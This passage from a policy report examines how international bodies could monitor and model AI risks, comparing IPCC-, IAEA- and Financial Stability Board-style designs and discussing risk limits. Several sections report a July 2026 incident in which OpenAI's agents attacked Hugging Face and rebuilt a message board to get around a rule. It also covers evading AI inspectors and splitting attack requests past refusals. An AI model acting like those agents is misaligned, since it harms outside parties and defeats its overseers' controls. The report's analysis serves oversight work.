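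The other part, led by Britain, tested hacking ability. When the institutes doubled the amount of text the AI models could process, the models solved almost no extra tasks. The institutes also found technical faults in 13–40% of the tasks that the models had failed. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and 24 of its 60 failures involve such a fault. Leaving those 24 out would raise its success rate from 40% to 53%. The institutes noted that the models could have solved the affected tasks another way, so leaving them all out might overstate the models' ability.

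These results are useful mainly for improving later tests. The institutes used public benchmarks and did not name the AI models, so no government could use the results to decide whether a particular product was safe. The institutes have since written guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out an AI model's full ability and make results comparable. They finished it around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, and the members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

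Individual institutes see much more than the network publishes. UK AISI, for example, tested OpenAI's latest models with their safeguards switched off. But an institute that learns something important from a developer may not be free to tell the other nine. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a post in which the Canadian institute recommended publishing an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons.

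Test questions also become less useful when too many people have them. The US member of the network recently worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell explained that AI models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests, so governments need tests the models have never seen. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but it means other countries have to trust results they can't check.

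The United States is also less involved in the joint work than its membership suggests. It is not listed as a participant in the third test, or in the earlier test of safety across languages described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). It did host the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Afterwards its institute, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026). Other members presumably have national interests too, but if members disagree about a test, an American absence leaves out the government closest to most of the leading developers.

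### Incidents, direct talks and research priorities

The OECD's main contribution is a common way of describing AI incidents. Its incident database draws largely on news reports, so it misses attacks that victims keep quiet and faults that companies fix privately. The OECD also publishes voluntary answers from AI developers about how they manage risk. Neither source shows how often incidents happen.

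The US–China channel could carry more sensitive information. Axios reported that the United States announced the channel and a regular dialogue on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The next exchange is due by November. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's comparison, so a warning between them could reach the governments of nearly all the leading developers.

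However, a government can pass on only what it knows. In July, OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese company, a channel between governments could have identified the source sooner only if OpenAI had told the US government about the agents' message board in June. Each side also has reasons to keep quiet about its most capable systems, particularly if they have military uses. Other countries have no right to hear what the two sides tell each other, although their companies and hospitals may use the same AI models.

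Scientists from several countries first drew up the Singapore Consensus in 2025 to identify research that rival companies and governments could all support. The 2026 edition from the Singapore AI Safety Institute covers ways to control highly capable AI systems, respond to incidents and build institutions for AI agents. Its companion report lists ten principles for agents, including that an agent should have no more access than it needs, and that people should be able to trace its identity and interrupt it. OpenAI's test in July, in which many agents shared one login, would have been hard to reconcile with the principle of traceable identity. But developers don't have to follow these principles, and people can agree that a problem deserves research much more easily than they can agree on how dangerous it is.

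### What nobody does yet

None of the six regularly publishes comparable estimates of the likelihood and severity of the main harms from AI. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report come closest to covering the full range of harms, but they mostly describe the evidence in words. The institutes measure some of the inputs that a risk model needs, such as AI models' hacking ability, but don't estimate how much damage would follow.

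No international body tracks how the components of AI ecosystems depend on one another. The UN panel called for more research into the global supply chain, and the Singapore Consensus treats ecosystem monitoring as a research topic. A government that wants to know how many of its hospitals rely on the same AI model would have to find out for itself.

There is also no worldwide right to obtain evidence from developers, and no duty to respond to a warning. The European Union is a partial exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the Act enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). But the Act covers models that developers offer in the EU, so it may not cover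 a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory abroad, as OpenAI used its agents in July. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body with its own registry of incidents, partly because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough.

The UN panel could not fill all these gaps even with more money and better access, because its founding resolution excludes military AI. This leaves out some of the most serious possible harms. Military and civilian AI are also hard to separate, since the same model can help a criminal or an army break into a power company's network.

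Governments may do some of this work in secret. Allied institutes may exchange test results, and the United States and China may compare their views of the danger. But that would do little to help countries outside those arrangements. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

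## How could a shared risk-modelling body work?

Many of those 118 countries would struggle to build risk models of advanced AI themselves, but they could use the results if a shared body published them. Nobody has yet run a full cycle of shared risk modelling for AI. Climate scientists have compared their models systematically since 1995, though. The 22 experts brought together by Jackson and colleagues discussed how AI risk modellers could do something similar.

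### One working cycle

Suppose the body wants to know how much AI adds to the risk of ransomware attacks on hospitals. It first agrees with its members on scenarios that specify who attacks, which AI models the attackers can use, how well the hospitals protect themselves, and how to measure the harm. If one team counted ransom payments and another counted delayed operations, nobody could compare their answers. For cyberattacks, the teams can take the list of attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues know of no similar framework for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so agreeing on those scenarios would probably take much longer.

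The body then collects evidence, such as test results and records of misuse from AI developers, incident reports from hospitals, and traces of past attacks from security firms. Every team gets the same collection, with a note of where each figure came from and how reliable it is. Evidence that is too sensitive to copy could stay with its owner, where one approved member of each team could read it.

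Next, several teams build risk models separately. Each team chooses its own diagram and fills the gaps in the evidence with its own assumptions. No team sees another's results until all have finished, because a team with an unusual answer might otherwise adjust it to match the rest.

When the body compares the results, it looks for the cause of any disagreement. In the invented figures below, the teams first use their own assumptions. They then repeat the calculation assuming that 100 gangs attack hospitals, and repeat it again assuming also that each attack hits only one hospital.

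| Invented yearly damage | Own assumptions | 100 gangs | 100 gangs, one hospital per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Team B | $400m | $40m | $40m |
| Team C | $120m | $120m | $45m |

Team B's first estimate was high because it assumed 1,000 gangs. Team C's was high because it assumed that many hospitals share a hosting service, so one attack can stop several of them. The body now knows that it should investigate how many gangs there are and how many hospitals share a host. Averaging the original answers would have given $187m, which is not close to any team's estimate, and would have hidden both questions.

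The body then publishes a synthesis that gives the range of estimates, explains why they differ, and lists the safeguards that help under every team's assumptions. Governments and hospitals decide how to respond.

Finally, the body revises the work when something important changes. It should decide in advance which events trigger a revision, so that nobody can delay one because the news is inconvenient. The workshop suggested surprising test results and the failure of an important assumption as triggers, besides new AI models and new kinds of attack.

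It would be more practical to revise a risk model when a new AI model passes an agreed test than after every major release, and to recalculate only the steps that the test affects. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so revising after every major release would have meant starting two revisions in about eleven weeks. SaferAI needed weeks or months to consult experts about a single scenario, and workshop participants already worried that risk modellers and evaluators lacked the resources to keep up.

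### How climate scientists compare their models

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project organises this kind of comparison for climate science. In its sixth round, research groups around the world ran about 100 climate models. Every group carried out a few standard experiments, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a simulation of the climate since 1850. Many then ran agreed scenarios for the rest of this century, from rapid cuts in emissions to continued growth. Other researchers write the emissions scenarios, so the climate modellers don't have to predict politics. The groups publish their results in a common format, which lets anyone compare them.

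Some experiments isolate one part of a model. For example, the organisers can give every model the same observed sea temperatures, so any remaining differences must come from how the models represent the atmosphere and the land. Fixing the number of gangs serves the same purpose in the hospital example.

Comparing models does not by itself show which one is right. In the sixth round, the models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Some of the models with the highest estimates also overestimated recent warming in simulations of the past. So in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also used temperature records and evidence about ancient climates, rather than simply averaging the models' estimates. It judged that the warming was likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C.

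AI risk modellers could fairly easily copy how this project is organised. They could also check their estimates of common crimes such as ransomware against records if victims reported more attacks, but they have no such records for catastrophes.

### Three possible designs

An institution has to run the cycle, and the choice of institution affects what evidence the teams can use and whether anyone acts on their results. Most proposals for AI borrow from the IPCC or from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, is a less common model.

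| | IPCC | IAEA | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Summarises research | Inspects nuclear material | Looks for dangers to the whole financial system |
| Source of authority | Governments approve the summary | Treaties and binding agreements | Members regulate banks in their own countries |
| Speed | Years | Regular inspections, but slow to agree on new rules | Months |
| Evidence | Mostly published research | Confidential records and site visits | Confidential data from regulators |

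### An IPCC for AI

The IPCC assesses published research and doesn't run its own climate models. Scientists in three working groups do the assessment, and representatives of 195 governments then go through a summary line by line until they all accept it, so no government can easily dismiss a sentence later.

The IPCC's process is slow. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) puts the whole process at five to seven years. If AI capability kept doubling every four months, it would double 18 times in six years and grow about 260,000-fold. Growth may well slow down, but a report that took that long would still describe AI systems that hardly anyone used any more. Relying on published research, as the IPCC does, would also be a problem, because AI companies keep much of the most recent evidence to themselves.

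The process also gives governments a chance to weaken the findings. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. Workshop participants criticised the IPCC for historically understating how fast the climate would change. Ordinary mistakes can also get past the many reviewers. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the panel did not admit the error until 2010.

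Researchers have proposed several ways to set up such a body for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, but acknowledged that there was little research for it to assess. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they recommended two. The UN would lead a broad report, prepared over several years with close involvement from governments. Independent scientists would report at least once a year on only the risks of advanced AI.

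Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the annual report. They judged the network of AI safety institutes the least vulnerable to political disputes but also the least inclusive. The OECD had the best record of producing technical reports every year, but it also had a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, scored well on independence and inclusion, but its funding was less reliable.

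The UN did not follow this advice. Independence protects its panel from the pressure the IPCC faces. But Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process would waste the UN's main advantage, which is that governments are more likely to accept conclusions they helped to write.

Other designs compromise between the two approaches. The UN's scientific committee on radiation lets governments supply data and comment on drafts, but not approve them. Pouget and colleagues think this works partly because radiation science changes slowly and the committee has only 31 member countries. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the job to the researchers who attend NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. These researchers could probably work faster than governments, but ministers would have less reason to feel bound by the result.

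### An IAEA for AI

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections. Inspectors measure nuclear material and compare it with the country's records. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency with similar powers as a long-term goal. It points out that the IAEA settled on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

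Even then, the inspectors missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. They regularly visited the country's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and reported no serious problems. They discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and some of it was at a site they had been visiting. Their inspections had mainly checked what Iraq had declared. Governments agreed on stronger inspection rules in 1997, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

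In 1992, IAEA measurements suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency reported this to the Security Council in 1993, yet North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors can provide evidence, but other governments have to decide what to do with it.

AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors in some ways. Uranium is difficult to produce and inspectors can weigh it, but anyone with access to an AI model's files can copy them. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspectors could check that a developer runs only authorised code, tests its AI models properly and applies its safeguards. A developer could try to evade them by hiding code or by finishing the work in an unregistered organisation.

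Inspectors would help risk modelling mainly by gathering evidence that developers do not volunteer. For example, an inspector at OpenAI in late June 2026 could have learned about the agents' message board, but might not have recognised its importance.

Political support for this design grew in September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). As quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the call asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee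 AI development* (2026).

The initiative is still only a request. Its text creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 political leaders who endorsed it at the launch, none of them from the United States, China, Britain or France. By November, more than 30 countries had backed it.

Some people prefer aviation as a model. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that nuclear technology was secret from the beginning, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but doesn't inspect the airlines itself. An AI agency that worked this way would need fewer inspectors and less access to company secrets. But it would depend on national regulators, which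 many countries do not yet have for AI.

### A Financial Stability Board for AI

The G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from about two dozen economies, including the United States and China. It has no treaty and can't give orders. Its influence comes from its members' legal power over banks in their own countries.

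The Financial Stability Board can work quickly. In June 2026 it asked for comments on 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, and it published the final report on 15 October (Financial Stability Board, 2026). That took about four months, which is about how long AI capability has recently taken to double. The practices are voluntary, but Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that they will influence how national regulators supervise banks.

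Working quickly also produces mistakes. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the board withdrew its July guidance telling firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The board did correct itself within three months, warning in its October report that AI agents do not reason like humans.

This design is the closest match for risks that arise between AI systems. Financial regulators share confidential data on how much the largest banks owe one another, and this helps them see which failures could spread. An AI version could map which hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same AI models and hosting services. The Financial Stability Board has already moved in this direction. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about the cyber risks of the most advanced AI models and called for greater resilience among firms'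 critical suppliers, according to the board's announcement.

But bank regulators can share this information because the law lets them demand it. Few countries have an AI regulator with similar powers, so the members of an AI board might have little to share.

The board's record also shows the limits of monitoring. Credit Suisse was on its list of banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, and such banks must have plans for closing without a public rescue. When Credit Suisse ran into trouble in 2023, the Swiss government set the plan aside and arranged a takeover with public support. Silicon Valley Bank was too small to be on the list, but its collapse days earlier had caused panic at other American banks. An AI board could likewise concentrate on the largest developers and miss a small supplier that many others depend on.

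Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" along these lines in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They wanted it to work alongside an IPCC-style scientific body. This seems sensible, because the two bodies would need different people and work at different speeds.

### Who builds, who audits and who sees the results

Any design needs someone to build the risk models and someone else to check them. The workshop proposed that developers build the first version and outsiders challenge it. This makes use of what developers know, but a developer that chose its own auditor would have reason to pick a lenient one, and the auditor would have reason to stay lenient to keep the work. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment, in which the body would draw an auditor from an approved pool.

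There may be too few qualified auditors for random selection to work well. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some of them have already helped the developers they would audit. If five organisations were qualified and four had recently worked with a particular developer, only one would be left to choose. The body could require auditors to wait, say, two years after helping a developer before auditing it, and pay to train new auditors in the meantime.

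The teams also need people who understand both the danger and the AI. A ransomware specialist may know how gangs choose their victims but not what an AI agent can do, and an AI researcher may have the opposite problem. Workshop participants noted that experts with both kinds of knowledge are rare, so the body would probably have to combine specialists in one team.

If the body disclosed its hospital ransomware results in tiers, the public might learn that the risk has risen and that offline backups help. Health ministries might also learn which hosting service many of their hospitals share. Only a small technical group would see which unpatched flaws the latest AI models can exploit.

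Workshop participants thought a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply to fewer situations. This is convincing for ransomware, because the steps of an attack are already public, but less so for biological weapons, where a detailed list of steps could help an attacker.

Tiers also make errors harder to find, because most readers can't check the evidence behind the public summary. The body could reduce this by letting reviewers from several countries see everything and publish whether they agree with the conclusions, without revealing the details.

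Without legal protection for early reports, a company's lawyers might advise staff to write nothing down. A reasonable rule would stop regulators and victims from using the report itself against the company but let them use other evidence of what it did, so that the company couldn't escape responsibility by reporting. The protection could also cover reports made before anything has gone wrong. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University for developers to confidentially notify a regulator about AI models with serious hacking abilities.

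Workshop participants also wanted an organisation independent of governments and companies to receive and pass on such reports. Models included NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots and the information-sharing centres that some industries run, where competing firms warn each other about attacks. Such an organisation might have saved OpenAI and Hugging Face the four days they took to match the stolen credentials, but only if OpenAI had recognised that its information was worth sending.

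Broad participation makes the results more acceptable, but it slows the work and gives more people a chance to weaken it. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend different arrangements for different decisions. For example, all members could choose the scenarios once a year, and a small technical group could revise the estimates within weeks of an important event.

### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is that the body would face political pressure. Governments with large AI industries would want low risk estimates, and so would the companies. The two-report system that Pouget and colleagues propose would help, because governments could negotiate over one report but not change the other. The body could also publish each team's results before governments discuss the summary, so that everyone could see what the governments had changed. Neither measure would stop a government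 from appointing sympathetic scientists or cutting the body's budget.

Critics may also worry that dangerous details will leak. The IAEA's experience is somewhat reassuring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the agency's claim that it has had no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970, although the agency is not a neutral judge of its own record. A leak could also do more damage in AI, because someone could send a file describing an attack around the world within minutes. The safest course is for the shared body never to hold the most dangerous details. A national institute could keep them and give the modelling teams only the probabilities they need.

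Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome, because companies have successfully resisted inspection before. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspection system. For AI, Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect data from companies, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass on the result. This could work for figures such as the number of accounts suspended for hacking, but less well for one company's new training method, which may be what the modellers need to know about.

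Rivalry between the United States and China could keep both countries out of the body. But rivals have cooperated on more sensitive matters. In the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons and checked each other's compliance mostly by satellite, because on-site inspections were politically too difficult. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how far the two countries could cooperate on checking AI commitments. They argue that verification could make each country more confident that the other was keeping its promises.

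Shared risk modelling requires less trust than an agreement to limit AI. American and Chinese teams could run the same scenarios and compare their results without showing each other their AI models. They would then know whether they disagreed about the danger, even if they might still disagree about what to do.

Rich countries would probably dominate the body at first because they have most of the experts and money, and this would affect the results. A scenario based on British hospitals might assume reliable electricity and a full-time security team, and so miss the main weaknesses of a rural clinic in Kenya. Many developing countries also worried about the cost of inspections during the IAEA negotiations. To reduce the imbalance, the body could give every member a say in choosing scenarios and pay for modelling teams in poorer countries. Inviting these countries to meetings is not enough.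 When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, the only speakers from the global South were member countries' representatives, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

Caputo and colleagues found that the variety of current approaches has encouraged experimentation, which is some reason to think that competing national bodies would learn faster. But a shared body does not need to impose one method. Climate research groups compete to build better models and still run the same core experiments. In the sixth round of their comparison project, researchers also organised more than 20 smaller projects on questions of their own.

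Shared scenarios could cause every team to overlook the same danger. Three models of an agreed ransomware scenario, for example, will not reveal a new kind of attack that the scenario leaves out. The body could reserve part of each team's budget for scenarios the team chooses itself, and treat any that prove important as candidates for the next cycle's shared scenarios.

### What could begin without a treaty

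Most of the working cycle needs no treaty. The climate comparison project, for example, began as an agreement among scientists. Governments can also create institutions quickly. The leaders of seven large economies set up the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in July 1989 without a treaty. It published its first 40 recommendations the following April.

The network of AI safety institutes could start with one scenario. Ransomware would be a good choice, because the steps of an attack are public and there are some records to check the results against. The institutes could agree on the scenario, ask three teams to model it using public evidence, and publish a comparison of the results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that Oxford researchers have already recommended regular joint reports by the institutes. China is not a member of the network, but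 a Chinese university could still run the published scenario.

A group of countries could also pool money and equipment. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil share testing facilities and set up common incident reporting. They also want these countries to admit AI products to their markets only after testing and independent audits. That would require national laws, which each country could pass separately.

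National laws could also protect people who report dangers and let regulators demand records from developers. But like the EU's AI Act, they might not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory abroad.

Regular cross-border inspections would probably need a treaty, as would any duty on governments to respond to a warning. UN members could start discussing both at an informal General Assembly meeting on AI, planned for 15 December 2026, or at the second Global Dialogue the following May. If the IAEA is any guide, agreeing on the inspection rules alone could take more than a decade.

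## What would global standards have to specify?

Countries can agree on technical standards without a treaty. A standard for AI risk modelling could specify the vocabulary and reporting format, the modelling procedure, the quality of the evidence, and the level of risk that society tolerates. Countries might agree on some of these and leave the others open.

Suppose two developers assess how much their AI models add to the risk of ransomware attacks on hospitals. One reports a "moderate" risk, and the other reports an extra $40m of damage a year. A common reporting format would require both to state the scenario, the period, the unit of harm and the range of uncertainty, so readers could compare the two results. A standard procedure would set out how to choose scenarios, allow for steps that depend on one another, and combine experts' answers. Rules on evidence might set a minimum number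 of experts and require tests with the AI model's safeguards switched off. Deciding whether $40m a year is too much would also require a limit on risk.

Vocabulary is probably the easiest place to start, but existing standards define even "risk" differently. Touzet and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This definition includes good outcomes as well as bad ones and mainly concerns the organisation's own objectives, so a developer could count sales lost to a delayed launch as a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers product safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. This is much closer to what risk modellers mean.

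Standards for AI ecosystems would need extra terms to describe what each AI system depends on. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list these dependencies. One proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI models, data and other components inside a product. If ten hospitals had such lists for their scheduling systems, they could compare them to see whether they all relied on the same AI model.

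### Why tolerated risk is a political choice

Scientists can estimate that an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, but they cannot determine from evidence alone whether we should accept that risk. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, the same as for a product that reliably kills 100 people every year. Some people would consider the two equally bad. Others would pay much more to avoid the disaster, because a society might never recover from it.

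The answer also depends on who benefits. A country with a large AI industry gets jobs and tax revenue, while a country without one may share the risk and get much less. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of risk levels an important political question, which governments have so far mostly left to AI companies. They suggest surveying the people affected, or looking at which risks people already accept. But people choose to drive and benefit from it, so their acceptance of that risk doesn't show that they would accept being exposed, without a choice, to a pandemic that a stranger created with the help of AI.

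Governments have made such choices for other technologies. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these published limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that leaves engineers room for judgement.

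### Fixed cases and probabilities in other industries

Nuclear power, aviation and banking combine two kinds of analysis. In fixed-case (deterministic) analysis, the regulator names a severe event and the operator has to show that the system would survive it, however unlikely the event is. The result is a pass or a fail. In probabilistic analysis, the operator considers as many events as possible and estimates how likely and how harmful each one is.

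A nuclear operator, for example, has to show that its emergency cooling would protect the core if a major pipe broke and the most important safety system failed at the same time. The operator also models thousands of accident sequences to estimate the chance of core damage, a radioactive release, and harm to people nearby. The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. The first, which tests a fixed case, does not require guessing how often pipes break, but it can miss a combination of small faults like the one at Three Mile Island.

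A large passenger aircraft must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment during take-off. US regulators also require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

Regulators derived that limit by dividing up a larger one. Records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one accident per ten million hours from all such faults together. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults, and gave each an equal share. Anyone setting a similar limit for AI would have no accident record to start from.

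Even a strict limit can fail if the analysis behind it is wrong. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in a new control system. It therefore did not class the fault as catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply.

Banks rely more on probabilities. A common measure is value-at-risk. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at 95% is $1m, it expects to lose no more than $1m on 95% of days. Regulators also run stress tests, in which banks must show they would survive a specified recession or market crash. These tests can omit the shock that actually happens. In early 2023, rising interest rates had left several American banks with heavy losses on their bonds, while the Federal Reserve's recent severe scenarios had assumed low or falling rates.

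| | Fixed severe case | Probability estimate | International rules | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Major pipe break plus the failure of a safety system | Yearly chance of core damage | IAEA | National nuclear regulators |
| Aviation | Engine failure during take-off | Catastrophic failures per flight hour | International Civil Aviation Organization | National or regional aviation regulators |
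| Banking | Severe recession or market crash | Chance of losing more than a given amount | Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators | Central banks and national regulators |

The international bodies mostly set common methods and minimum requirements, while national regulators check individual plants, aircraft and banks. The Basel Committee comes closest to setting a worldwide limit, because it agrees how much capital banks must hold against losses, but its rules have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them.

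These arrangements also took time. According to Touzet and colleagues, the aviation organisation published its first safety management manual in 2006, and the practices became an international requirement in 2013.

### Why fixed cases are hard to define for AI

A fixed test case is most useful when a system that passes it will also cope with milder events. A reactor that survives a major pipe break will usually survive a smaller one, though Three Mile Island was an exception. For AI models, the most severe case is hard to identify. A model may refuse an open request to help with a cyberattack but agree when someone splits the same attack into innocent-looking parts.

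Touzet and colleagues give several reasons why regulators cannot draw up a reliable list of cases. Any list of scenarios for general-purpose AI will be incomplete, and engineers cannot calculate how an AI model will respond the way they can calculate a reactor's response from physics. AI models may also find ways around a rule, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board. Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test.

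Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and they call for research into AI systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe. This research would be very valuable if it succeeded, but a limit of zero is stricter than any in the industries they compare. Passing a fixed case shows that an aircraft can survive one engine failure, but the aircraft could still crash for other reasons. Similarly, a proof about AI would cover only the behaviour and surroundings that the engineers had described.

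Fixed test cases may work better for the rest of the AI ecosystem. A regulator could ask whether ten hospitals can keep treating urgent patients if the AI model they share stops working for 24 hours. It could ask a developer to show that staff can stop 1,000 agents within a minute, even if all the agents have the same stolen login. Neither test requires the regulator to predict why the AI fails. These tests would not reveal a hidden danger in the model, but they could limit the damage it does.

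### Dividing a worldwide limit

Suppose the world decides to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe. Ten developers each run five AI models, making 50 in total. If regulators divide the risk equally, each model's share is

(1/10,000) / 50 = 1/500,000 a year.

This calculation is easy, but it leaves out a lot. First, it counts only the catastrophes that a single AI model causes. If agents from two developers cause one together, each developer may leave it out of its own assessment. Regulators could reserve part of the total for such cases. Reserving half would reduce each model's share to 1 in a million.

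If all 50 AI models fail only when the same hosting service fails, the chance of at least one failure is 1 in 500,000, well within the limit. But all 50 would then fail together, which could do far more harm than the regulators had in mind when they chose the limit. A limit on likelihood therefore needs to state how severe a failure it covers, and regulators need to know which components the models share.

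New developers would also use up part of the total. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety rules cite estimates that hundreds of AI models will soon exceed the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. With 200 models, an equal share would be 1 in 2 million. Regulators would have to tighten the limit for existing developers whenever a new one arrived, or reserve part of the total for newcomers.

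Separate national limits may also add up to more than the intended total. Suppose the ten developers are split equally between two countries, and each country allows its developers a total risk of 1 in 10,000. Both governments can say they have met the world's target, but the combined risk is twice that target.

| Invented example | Limit per AI model, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 AI models with equal shares | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
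| 25 more models arrive, same limit | 1 in 500,000 | About 1 in 6,700 |
| 25 more models arrive, limit recalculated | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two countries each allow 1 in 10,000 for 25 models | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Equal shares may not be fair or sensible. A model with 500 million users would get the same allowance as one with 5,000, and a developer could get a larger allowance by splitting one product into five. Aviation avoids some of these problems by setting limits per flight hour, but then the total risk grows with the amount of flying. AI has no agreed equivalent of a flight hour, and an hour of an agent's work might involve sorting email or controlling a power grid.

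A limit of 1 in 500,000 would also be almost impossible to check against experience. By the rule of three, regulators would need about 1.5 million model-years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the limit was being met. They would have to rely on risk models instead, and experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. For now, a worldwide limit would be more useful for getting governments to discuss the total risk than as a pass mark for individual AI models.

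### What present rules require

The EU's code of practice has the most detailed rules on risk modelling. Measure 3.3 requires developers that sign the code to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to build on scenarios they have developed for each major risk. The code does not name a method, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods are state of the art, so a developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a risk model complies.

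Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in a form that "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". A developer may call a risk "moderate", or give a range for its probability in percent and its severity in euros. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it sets and justifies itself. For the main categories of risk, these criteria must include measurable levels of AI capability and may also include risk estimates, so a developer could estimate the probability of a disaster but base its decision mainly on a test score.

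The code is more specific about evidence from tests. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and explain how they ran and scored it. This would help an expert notice a badly designed test, but not a bad assumption about how many criminals will use the AI model.

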